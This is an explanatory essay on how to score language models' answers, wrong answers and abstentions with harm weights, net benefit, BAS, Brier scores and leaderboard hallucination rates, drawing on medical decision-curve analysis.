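| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

Raising the claimed probability of being correct from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to the score if the answer is correct and subtracts 2.21 if it is wrong, so exaggeration rarely helps. If the claimed probability is s and the true probability is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero only when s = p, where the expected score is highest.

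For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct scores 0.34 on average if the model's stated confidence is 70%, but 0.21 if it is 90% and 0.29 if it is 50%. Stating 90% gives the answer to readers with thresholds between 70% and 90%, for whom it isn't reliable enough, while stating 50% withholds it from readers with thresholds between 50% and 70%, who would have been right to use it. BAS is therefore a proper score, unlike the net reclassification improvement. A model that states its true probabilities never has an expected score below zero, so a clearly negative BAS is a sign of overconfidence.

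Wu and colleagues tested twelve older models, from 2024 and 2025, on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions from MedQA, and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. All twelve had a positive BAS on MedQA, from 0.39 to 0.76, and a negative BAS on SimpleQA, from −0.48 to −3.86. Each would therefore have scored higher on SimpleQA by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

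The models differed most on AIME. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the problems and had a BAS of −5.06, while the open-weight model GPT-oss solved 75.0% and had a BAS of 0.57. Accuracy doesn't explain all of this gap. Mistral's small model solved 5.0% but had a BAS of −1.68, much better than GPT-4o's, because it gave its wrong answers with less extreme confidence.

An intervention can raise BAS without making any answer more accurate. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 improved from −2.97 to −0.25 when the prompt asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each. Adjusting its original confidence values to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions raised its BAS to 0.02. Llama 3.3 was right 19.4% of the time, and a model with that accuracy would also score 0.02 by stating 19.4% confidence in every answer. The adjustment removed the overconfidence, but the new values did little to separate correct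 answers from wrong ones.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate whether AI agents had completed a set of business tasks. Its BAS was −2.48 when it gave a single overall estimate, and 0.06 when told to break each task into separate claims, rate each claim and multiply the ratings.

### The Brier score and cost curves

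The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, is also an average over all thresholds. This is easiest to see with a cost curve, which plots losses instead of benefits. Computer scientists developed cost curves separately from decision curves, and Millard and colleagues compare the two. The Brier curve is the type of cost curve closest to a decision curve. It assigns a loss of 2(1 − t) to withholding a correct answer and 2t to giving a wrong one, and the area under it is the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace a derivation of the Brier score from decisions back to 1966, although Wu and colleagues credit only BAS, among the six measures they compare, with such a derivation.

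Millard and colleagues prove that a decision curve and a Brier curve always rank the same model higher at any single threshold. Averaging each curve over thresholds can still produce different rankings, because the curves use different units. Net benefit fixes the value of a correct answer at 1 and sets no limit on the penalty for a wrong one, whereas the Brier curve fixes the sum of the penalties for the two types of error.

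The table shows how much weight three scores give to the losses on a Brier curve at different thresholds, relative to their weight at a threshold of 50%. The third, log loss, is another proper score, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Threshold | Harm weight | Brier score | BAS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
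| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 50 | 25 |

Wu and colleagues give an example in which these differences matter. Two models each answer four questions and get two right. The first has only 1% confidence in one of its correct answers, and the second has 99% confidence in one of its wrong answers. They have the same Brier score and log loss, but the first has a BAS of 0.22 and the second has a BAS of −0.46. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage of BAS because a confident error is often worse than needless caution, but how much worse depends on how the model is used.

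### Thresholds that nobody holds

A uniform average includes thresholds that no reasonable person would use for the decision in question. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows that including them can favor the test that is worse for patients. In the paper's main example, surgeons choose between two tests for whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is a fairly minor procedure, but if the surgeon misses the spread, the cancer comes back.

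| Per 1,000 patients | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread found (of 200) | 100 | 190 |
| Needless removals (of 800) | 40 | 400 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |

At a 5% threshold, missing one case is as bad as 19 needless removals, so the sensitive test is clearly better. But the specific test has a better (lower) Brier score, even when each test result is converted into the patient's actual probability of disease (0.117 against 0.139). The two tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%. The specific test is better at higher thresholds, which make up four fifths of the range, although no surgeon would use them here. Operating on nobody also has a much better Brier score than operating on everybody (0.20 against 0.80), but operating on everybody has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold.

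With BAS, the extreme thresholds are at the top of the scale. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to 8.21. More than half of that loss comes from thresholds above 99%, where the harm weight is over 99. A cap of 99% would have limited the loss to 3.62.

The cap matters because models often report complete certainty. King and colleagues also had Qwen-3.8 27B judge ten times whether an agent had succeeded, and used the share of "true" verdicts as its confidence. On the business tasks, this method had a BAS of −13.72. This is below the lowest possible score for a single answer under Wu and colleagues' cap, so King and colleagues must have allowed confidence values closer to 1. Asking the same model directly for its confidence gave a BAS of −0.57, although the two methods' Brier scores were almost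 the same (0.45 and 0.47).

*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average can mislead when a correct decision is worth more to some people than to others. In its example, two groups of patients have treatment thresholds of 10% and 11%. The treatment hardly matters to one group but is life or death for the other, so it makes no sense to weight the two thresholds equally. The paper also shows that changing the unit of measurement can change which model has the better average.

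The consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro shows such a reversal. Suppose half of its users have a harm weight of 0.2 and half have a harm weight of 1. If a correct answer is worth the same to all of them, the average net benefit is 0.556 with the check and 0.542 without it. If instead a wrong answer does the same harm to all of them, their harm weights stay the same, but a correct answer is worth five times as much to the first group as to the second. The average net benefit, now measured in wrong answers avoided, is 1.74 with the check and 1.85 without it, so the system without the check does better.

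### Weighting functions bring the choice back

Defenders of averaging reply that an evaluator can leave out implausible thresholds. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over a chosen range of thresholds. They illustrate it with tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, for which experts have suggested risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Of four prediction models, the one that the researchers had tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score within the suggested range. When they repeated Assel and colleagues' comparisons with a limited range, the rankings closely followed net benefit at a 5% threshold.

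This answers the objection about implausible thresholds, but someone has to choose the range. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it takes the same clinical reasoning as choosing a range for a decision curve. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use a weighting function, which can give some thresholds in the range more weight than others. In their 2024 preprint, they chose a function for heart disease after talking to a clinician. The weight rises as the threshold approaches a 10% risk, where British doctors start prescribing statins, and is zero above that.

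Wu and colleagues also define weighted versions of BAS, and prove that stating true probabilities is still the best policy if almost every threshold has some weight. Their "safety-critical" version uses the weight 3t², which they don't derive from any particular use. It puts 27% of the total weight on thresholds above 90%, compared with 10% in the uniform version, and lowers GPT-4o's BAS on AIME from −5.06 to −13.61.

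For a system that gives every reader the same answers, any weighted average of net benefit is equivalent to a single harm weight. C and W are then constant, so the average of C − L × W is C minus the average L times W. GPT-5 with the consistency check, which had 0.42 correct and 0.14 wrong, shows how much depends on the upper end of the range:

| Thresholds averaged | Range of harm weights | Equivalent single harm weight | Average net benefit |
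|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 1 to 4 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| 50% to 90% | 1 to 9 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| 50% to 95% | 1 to 19 | 4.1 | −0.16 |
| 50% to 99% | 1 to 99 | 7.0 | −0.56 |

A developer who prefers the first row can call the system useful, and a critic who prefers the last can call it harmful. Both can say they averaged over a range instead of picking a weight. Publishing the equivalent harm weight would show readers where the developer and critic disagree.

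The unit also affects the result here. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) averages over two thresholds, scoring a correct answer as 1 − t and a wrong one as −t at threshold t. If the thresholds were 50% and 90%, this average would be equivalent to using a harm weight of 2.3 for a system that gave the same answers at both. Averaging net benefit instead would make the weight 5.

An average is more useful when a system adapts its answers to the threshold and its users differ in ways the operator can't see. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend their measure for the equivalent situation in medicine, where doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. They want researchers to publish the measure alongside the decision curve.

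### The missing confidence values

Calculating BAS or a Brier score requires a confidence value for every answer, including those the system would withhold. A record of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions doesn't contain these values. An evaluator could assign full confidence to every answer and zero confidence to every abstention, but the result would depend on the cap. Gemini 3 Pro with the consistency check would have a BAS of 0.28 with a cap of 0.99 and −0.13 with a cap of 0.9999. Without a cap, one wrong answer would make the score minus infinity, because the average harm weight over all thresholds is infinite.

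Asking the model for its confidence supplies the missing numbers, but the model may still answer when its stated confidence implies that it should abstain, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues required the models to answer every question, so the abstentions existed only in the calculation. A high BAS therefore predicts good results for a system in which separate software withholds the low-confidence answers, but it doesn't show that the model would abstain by itself.

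Some scores need even more information. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) proposes one that uses the model's probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". In its basic form, the score subtracts the total probability of the wrong options from the probability of the correct one, then multiplies the result by one minus the probability of "I don't know". Suppose two models both give the correct option 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know" and scores −0.19, while the second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know" and scores +0.12. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities, and an evaluator can't reconstruct them from a transition table.

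## Reporting the outcomes separately, and the weights hidden in scorecards

An evaluator can avoid confidence values and averages by publishing the outcomes separately and letting readers weigh them. In medicine, some critics of the net reclassification improvement (NRI) recommend reporting its two components, one for people with the disease and one for people without it, instead of their sum.

### The case for separate figures

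Very different results can have nearly the same sum. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index* tested two models that predict which hospital patients will have to return unexpectedly, using a third model as the baseline. The NRI was 0.042 for the LACE+ index and 0.043 for the Epic model. LACE+ had net improvements of about 1% among the patients who returned and 3% among those who didn't. The Epic model had a net improvement of 72% among the patients who returned and a net worsening of 67% among the others, because it moved most patients into a higher risk category whether or not they came back. A hospital that gives extra care to high-risk patients would have far more work with the Epic model, which the two sums don't show.

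Pepe (2011), in *Problems with risk reclassification methods for evaluating prediction models*, argued for publishing the two components because they are more clinically relevant than the sum. Pepe and Janes (2011), in *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification*, went further and suggested that researchers may not need a single number at all. Their illustration has 10,000 people, 1,017 of whom have the disease, and an NRI of 17.4% (10.0% plus 7.4%). They would report how the share of people in each risk category changed:

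| Change in share | Low risk (below 5%) | Medium risk (5–20%) | High risk (above 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | −2.1 points | −6.3 points | +8.4 points |
| People without it | +7.1 points | −6.6 points | −0.5 points |

This table shows doctors that if they treat everyone in the high-risk category, the new model would get treatment to 8.4% more of the people who need it and spare 0.5% of those who don't. They couldn't learn either fact from the 17.4% figure alone.

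Kerr and colleagues also see "no compelling advantage" in adding the components together. They find the totals in each category the most useful summary, and their calcium data show why. With dividing lines at 3% and 10% risk, the new model put 314 more healthy people in the low-risk category, 156 more in the high-risk category and 470 fewer in the medium-risk category. The NRI's component for healthy people is +0.023, which looks like a small gain. But if the harm of moving a healthy person from medium to high risk is more than twice the benefit of moving one from medium to low, the new model is worse for healthy people overall. Readers can work this out from the category totals but not from the component.

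For a language model, the equivalent is to publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after an intervention. Readers can use these shares to calculate the net benefit at any harm weight, but they can't recover the shares from a single net benefit. A net benefit of 0.37 at L = 1 could belong to the more cautious model in the running example, which answers 53.5% of questions correctly and 16.5% wrongly, or to one that answers 37% correctly and abstains on the rest. A pharmacy might want the second model because it gives no wrong answers, while a quiz website would want the first.

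Separate figures also show where an improvement came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a document that gives the new model's test results, includes four tests of factual recall without web search. It reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had improved its score mainly by abstaining when unsure, whereas Mythos 5 improved by answering more questions correctly. On three of the four tests, Opus 4.8 still had the lowest share of wrong answers of any model compared. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false answers might therefore stay with Opus 4.8, even though Mythos 5 has a much higher overall score on all four.

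### Someone still has to choose

Separate figures are enough to choose between two models only when one gives at least as many correct answers and no more wrong ones. Otherwise, whoever picks a model has to decide how many correct answers to give up for each wrong one avoided. A developer who adopts the intervention in the running example acts as if L is at least 0.48, its break-even harm weight, and one who rejects it acts as if L is at most 0.48, even if neither states a weight. Pepe's argument is therefore convincing about what to publish, but it doesn't help much in choosing a model.

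Public scorecards combine the outcomes anyway, because their readers want to know which model is best. The oldest scorecard is accuracy, which gives wrong answers a harm weight of zero, so guessing can never lower a model's score. Anthropic gives this as its reason for also reporting a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The net score is the net benefit at L = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This discourages wild guesses but still rewards answers that are wrong 45% of the time.

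The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same net score for its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

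At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader for each of its three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

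hallucination rate = W/(1 − C)

Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It got its low rate by leaving about half or more of them without a full answer.

Any two of these measures are enough to calculate the shares of correct and wrong answers. The following table shows these shares for two of the models, assuming that partial answers, like abstentions, count as zero in the net score.

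| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net benefit at L = 0 (accuracy) | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Net benefit at L = 1 (net score) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Net benefit at L = 5 | 0.36 | −0.42 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for readers whose harm weight (L) is below about 0.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better above that. On this test, Fable 5.1 does worse than a model that never answers once L exceeds 3.1, while Gemini 4 Carbon does better than such a model until L reaches about 13. A clinic with L = 5 would therefore consider Gemini 4 Carbon useful and Fable 5.1 harmful, but the official ranking, which is right for a reader with L = 1, puts them only 8 points apart. Artificial Analysis deserves credit for publishing enough data to calculate these thresholds.

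### A harm weight that moves with the score

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 5.0.1 doesn't use the net score. Instead, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Out of 100 index points, a model therefore gets

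S = 10C + 5 × [1 − W/(1 − C)]

from this test. This looks as if knowledge counts twice as much as avoiding false answers, but the actual exchange rate depends on how well the model is already doing.

To find that rate, suppose that a model stops abstaining on a small share x of the questions. If its new answers are all wrong, it loses 5x/(1 − C) points. If they are all correct, it gains 10x points for accuracy. But it now has fewer questions without a correct answer, so its existing wrong answers make up a larger share of them and its hallucination rate rises. This takes away 5Wx/(1 − C)² points. The harm weight is the loss from wrong answers divided by the overall gain from correct ones:

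L = [5/(1 − C)] / [10 − 5W/(1 − C)²] = (1 − C) / [2(1 − C)² − W]

| Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Implied harm weight | Implied answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 43% | 1.0 | 51% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 50% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 75% | 20 | 95% |

If two models give the same user the same extra answer, and it is 60% likely to be right, the model in the first row gains index points and the model in the last row loses them. Nothing about the user's situation justifies the difference. The NRI has the same flaw when applied to language models, since its exchange rate also depends on how many questions the model got right. The choice of test questions also affects the implied harm weight. If a test maker removes questions that every model answers correctly, C falls while the hallucination rate stays the same, so the weight falls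 for every model.

When W is greater than 2(1 − C)², a model loses points by turning abstentions into correct answers. Suppose a model answers 2,100 of the 3,000 questions correctly and 840 incorrectly, and abstains on 60. It then learns the answers to 30 of those 60, and nothing else changes. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 840/900 = 93.3% to 840/870 = 96.6%, and its score falls from 7.33 to 7.27.

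This can happen only to models that get more than half of the questions right, so it would hardly have mattered when the test was new. It matters now because Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers, 0.22, is already slightly above the limit of 2 × 0.32² = 0.205. The published figures are rounded, but nearly all the values they could have been rounded from are above the limit too. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its score would fall by about 0.01 points. That is too small to change a ranking, but the score should have risen by 0.1 points.

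The hallucination rate is a reasonable measure on its own because it describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which accuracy leaves out. But it is easy to misread. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%. Adding the rate to accuracy is a mistake because the two have different denominators. The sum is still sensible for some large comparisons. A model that never answers gets 5 points and one that always answers gets 10C, so always answering is better when more than half of the answers are correct, just as with the net score. The problem appears when a developer is deciding whether the model should answer slightly more or slightly fewer questions.

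Artificial Analysis could fix this by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. The harm weight would then always be 0.5 with 10C + 5 × (1 − W), and always 1 with 7.5C + 7.5 × (1 − W), so readers could see the weight and disagree with it.

A release from earlier in 2026 shows how the two components can affect the index in opposite directions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. Under the current index weights, that rise would subtract 0.7 points, exactly as much as a model gains by answering another 7% of the questions correctly.

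Other parts of the index reward answering. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, makes up 10% of the index and counts only correct answers, so its harm weight is zero. Suppose that a developer makes a model more cautious on both HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and that 60% of its answers are correct and 10% wrong on each. Each percentage point of correct answers lost on both tests then lowers the index by 0.169 points, compared with 0.069 for a loss on AA-Omniscience alone, but avoiding wrong answers still earns points only on AA-Omniscience. The implied harm weight therefore falls from 1.8 to 0.7.

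Some tests of AI agents are less strict about harm than they seem, because an agent that declines a task gets zero, the same score as one that does harm. In AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the index, an agent works with simulated business software and gets zero for a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, such as a rule against altering a certain record. In Harvey LAB-AA, a separate test of legal work, a document with one serious hallucination gets zero even if it meets every other requirement. An attempt can therefore never score worse than declining, however likely it is to do damage. To make declining worthwhile, the test would have to give a harmful attempt less than zero.

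### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's next release after Mythos 5 in the same line shows how much a single weight can hide. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. (Anthropic used the published questions from the earlier version of the test, so this score isn't comparable with the 46 for Fable 5.1 on the v1.1 leaderboard.)

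A review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, blames overconfidence for the lack of improvement and notes that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only 2% of the time. Together with the net score, this implies that about 77.5% of its responses were correct and 20.5% were wrong. Anthropic gives the shares for Mythos 5 only in a chart, but the description in the text is enough to narrow down the break-even harm weight. Let d be the fall in the share of abstentions and n the fall in the net score. The shares of correct and wrong answers together rose by d, and wrong answers rose by n more than correct ones did. Correct answers therefore rose by (d − n)/2 and wrong answers by (d + n)/2, so the two models break even at

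L = (d − n)/(d + n)

The break-even harm weight is below 1 whenever the net score fell. For example, if abstentions fell by 10 percentage points and the net score fell by 1, the break-even weight is 9/11, or about 0.82. If the net score fell by 2 points instead, it is 0.67. Because the difference in net score was within the margin of error, the true break-even weight could also be 1 or slightly higher.

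The choice between two models can matter even when their net scores are nearly equal. Suppose again that abstentions fell by 10 points and the net score by 1, so that correct answers rose by 4.5 points and wrong answers by 5.5.

| Score | Mythos 5 (illustrative) | Mythos 5.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 0.73 | 0.775 | +0.045 |
| Net score (L = 1) | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Net benefit at L = 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
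| Intelligence Index points from this test | 9.5 | 8.2 | −1.3 |

With these figures, a casual user gains 45 correct answers per 1,000 questions, while a user with a harm weight of 3 loses the equivalent of 120 correct answers. The net score hardly changes because L = 1 happens to be close to the break-even weight. The Intelligence Index would penalize the new model heavily because its hallucination rate would rise from 56% to 91%.

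We can't infer Anthropic's harm weight from its decision to release Mythos 5.1, because the new model was also better at programming, scientific work and many other tasks. The system card discloses that the new model gives more wrong answers. A customer who uses it mainly for factual questions without web search could reasonably stay with Mythos 5, or add a filter that restores some of the lost abstentions.

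## Where the harm weight comes from

A customer choosing between two such models needs a harm weight. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, warn that the value of an answer depends on its context. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a made-up load limit for an elevator. They also point out that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so somebody else has to find the harm weight. Medical researchers have spent decades estimating the equivalent weight for treatments by asking people, observing their choices and adding up the costs of each outcome. The results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

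### Asking for a threshold

The simplest method is to ask people how sure they must be before acting. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* starts with a doctor who wouldn't order a biopsy at a 2% risk of cancer but would at 98%. The interviewer then moves the two figures toward each other until the doctor hesitates. An evaluator could ask a pharmacist about a language model's answers in the same way. If the pharmacist starts to hesitate over answers that are 90% likely to be right, the harm weight L is 9.

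*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* asks doctors to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret each kind of mistake. Someone who gives 60 to relying on a false answer and 20 to missing a correct one has a harm weight of 3.

Different questions often lead to different thresholds, though they should lead to the same one. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, surveyed 214 hospital doctors about a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. The median doctor considered a 5% probability of a clot high-risk, and the median number of patients doctors would treat to prevent one clot was 50. Because the drug prevents about 37% of clots, the second answer implies a threshold of 5.4%. That is close to the first answer, but the two answers from the same doctor were unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). A survey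 like this might give a usable typical value, but it would be a poor way to set a personal threshold for each user.

People's stated thresholds can also contradict the values they give to the outcomes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors would treat a patient who might have tuberculosis. Most doctors said they wouldn't treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, but thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs were around 2% to 3%. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5%, but the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, or 11.9% with cost and regret included.

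One explanation in the review is that doctors consider a death they cause worse than a death they fail to prevent. A developer may likewise consider giving a false answer worse than withholding an answer, and so set a higher L than the user would. No calculation can settle whether that is a bias or a legitimate moral view.

### Observing choices

Researchers can avoid asking for probabilities by having people choose between options. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a scan for bowel cancer. The enhanced version found one more cancer per 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary bowel examination. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find how many it took for each person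 to switch to the standard scan.

The median participant accepted 2,250 false alarms for one extra cancer found. The median was 4,250 for patients and 1,250 for professionals. But 4,250 was the highest number offered, and 30 participants, 27 of them patients, still accepted the trade-off at that number. The experiment therefore shows that patients put a very high value on finding a cancer, but it doesn't measure how high that value is.

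In a second set of choices, about polyps (growths that can become cancerous), the median was only 6 false alarms per extra detection. Much of the large difference from the cancer figure may come from the study's design rather than from participants' values. Participants accepted a rise in false alarms of 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps, only a threefold difference. The rest arises because the enhanced scan found 125 extra people with polyps for each extra cancer. Participants also saw these counts, but anyone who reacted mainly to the percentages would have produced a similar result.

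Inferring thresholds from real decisions avoids the problems of hypothetical ones. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) derived thresholds from the treatments doctors recommended, because doctors estimate probabilities poorly. Mittman and colleagues similarly found the predicted risk at which half of the patients received the drug. It was 0.55%, about a tenth of the threshold doctors gave in the survey. However, these doctors were using a calculator that labelled patients above 0.75% as high-risk, so their decisions partly reflect its advice.

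Choices also reflect beliefs, which may be wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. These payments set L at 1. AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. Inferring L from those answers would give too low a figure, because the participants were overconfident.

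### Adding up the costs

When the losses from each outcome can be measured, an evaluator can calculate the weight. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses an explicit cost model to judge when a language model should send a support ticket to a team and when it should leave the decision to a person. Suppose a person takes 2 minutes to sort a ticket, and a ticket sent to the wrong team wastes 20. Compared with abstaining, a correct automatic decision saves 2 minutes and a wrong one loses 18, so L is 18/2, or 9, and the model should decide only when its choice has at least a 90% chance of being correct.

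*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a similar rule, in which the best target error rate is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error. Here that is 2/20, or 10%. The paper applies this rule to the error rate among all the answers given, but it should apply to the chance of error in the least certain answer the system lets through. A system that averages 10% errors will usually let through some answers with a much higher chance of being wrong.

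Medical researchers often measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. In *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012) used QALYs to calculate a threshold instead of accepting the customary 2%. Such calculations still involve value judgments. For example, Mittman and colleagues got one threshold by counting only the patients' health and another by requiring each QALY gained to cost no more than $100,000.

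| Source of the threshold for preventing clots | Threshold | Patients above it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from patients' health alone | 0.3% | 75% |
| Doctors' behavior with the calculator | 0.55% | 29% |
| Calculated with a limit of $100,000 per QALY | 1.0% | 7% |
| Doctors' survey answers | 5% to 5.4% | under 0.5% |

Mittman and colleagues favor a threshold of about 0.5%, because the doctors' behavior and two other methods all gave values between 0.52% and 0.55%. This agreement is less persuasive than it seems, because neither of the other methods accounts for how much worse a clot is than an unnecessary injection. One maximized the sum of two accuracy measures, and the other converted the cut-off of an existing points system into a probability.

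### When a range is enough

With thresholds this far apart, critics can fairly say that a stated harm weight is subjective and that a developer could pick one that makes an intervention look good. The best reply is that the decision to use a filter implies a weight even if nobody states it. Vickers and colleagues make the related point that a predicted risk can't help a doctor make a decision if the doctor has no idea what threshold to compare it with. These replies justify stating a weight, but they don't show that any particular weight is correct.

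A range is easier to defend than a single number, but the range still depends on the patients and the setting. The urologist's range for prostate biopsies stopped at 20%. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a 2026 study of a prediction model that uses MRI scans, evaluated thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, and suggests that higher thresholds may suit patients with other serious illnesses or a limited life expectancy. An evaluator should therefore say whose range they are using.

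How precise the range must be depends on the break-even weight. A pharmacist who can't decide between 3 and 30 should still accept the intervention in the running example, because it breaks even at 0.48. But a clinic that considers any weight from 5 to 20 reasonable must work out its costs in more detail before it can judge Yang and Wu's richer set of actions, which breaks even at 13.5.

### Acronyms and elevators

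Even a well-chosen weight can mislead if it covers questions with very different stakes. Suppose a test has 800 questions about acronyms, with a harm weight of 0.25, and 200 about elevator load limits, with a harm weight of 19. The average weight is 4. The model gets 560 acronyms right and 240 wrong, and 150 load limits right and 50 wrong. Filter A withholds answers only about acronyms, and filter B only about load limits.

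| | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Change at the average L of 4 | Change with each question's own L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 160 | 160 | +480 | −120 |
| Filter B | 40 | 30 | +80 | +530 |

The average weight strongly favors filter A, which makes the model less useful for acronyms and leaves all 50 wrong load limits in place. With separate weights, filter A does harm and filter B is much better. Even with filter B, the model should decline all questions about elevators, because the filter leaves 110 correct load limits and 20 wrong ones, which score 110 − 19 × 20 = −270.

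The formula with a weight for each question is:

net benefit = (1/N) × Σ uᵢ × (cᵢ − Lᵢ × wᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is correct and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the value of a correct answer. The example sets every uᵢ to 1, but a correct load limit may well be worth more than a correct acronym. If all the uᵢ are equal, the average harm weight gives the right result only when wrong answers are equally common on high-stakes and other questions, both before and after the intervention. Filter A violates this condition by removing errors only from the low-stakes questions.

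To use this formula, an evaluator needs the outcome of every question. They also need to set the weights before seeing the results and include enough high-stakes questions that one or two lucky answers don't determine the conclusion.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigned each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for error. AI judges saw four questions at a time and picked the one where a failure would have the worst consequences and the one where it would have the mildest. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each question, and the researchers converted the scores into penalties. Comparisons like these can show that one error is worse than another, but how many correct answers an error is worth depends on the conversion the researchers chose.

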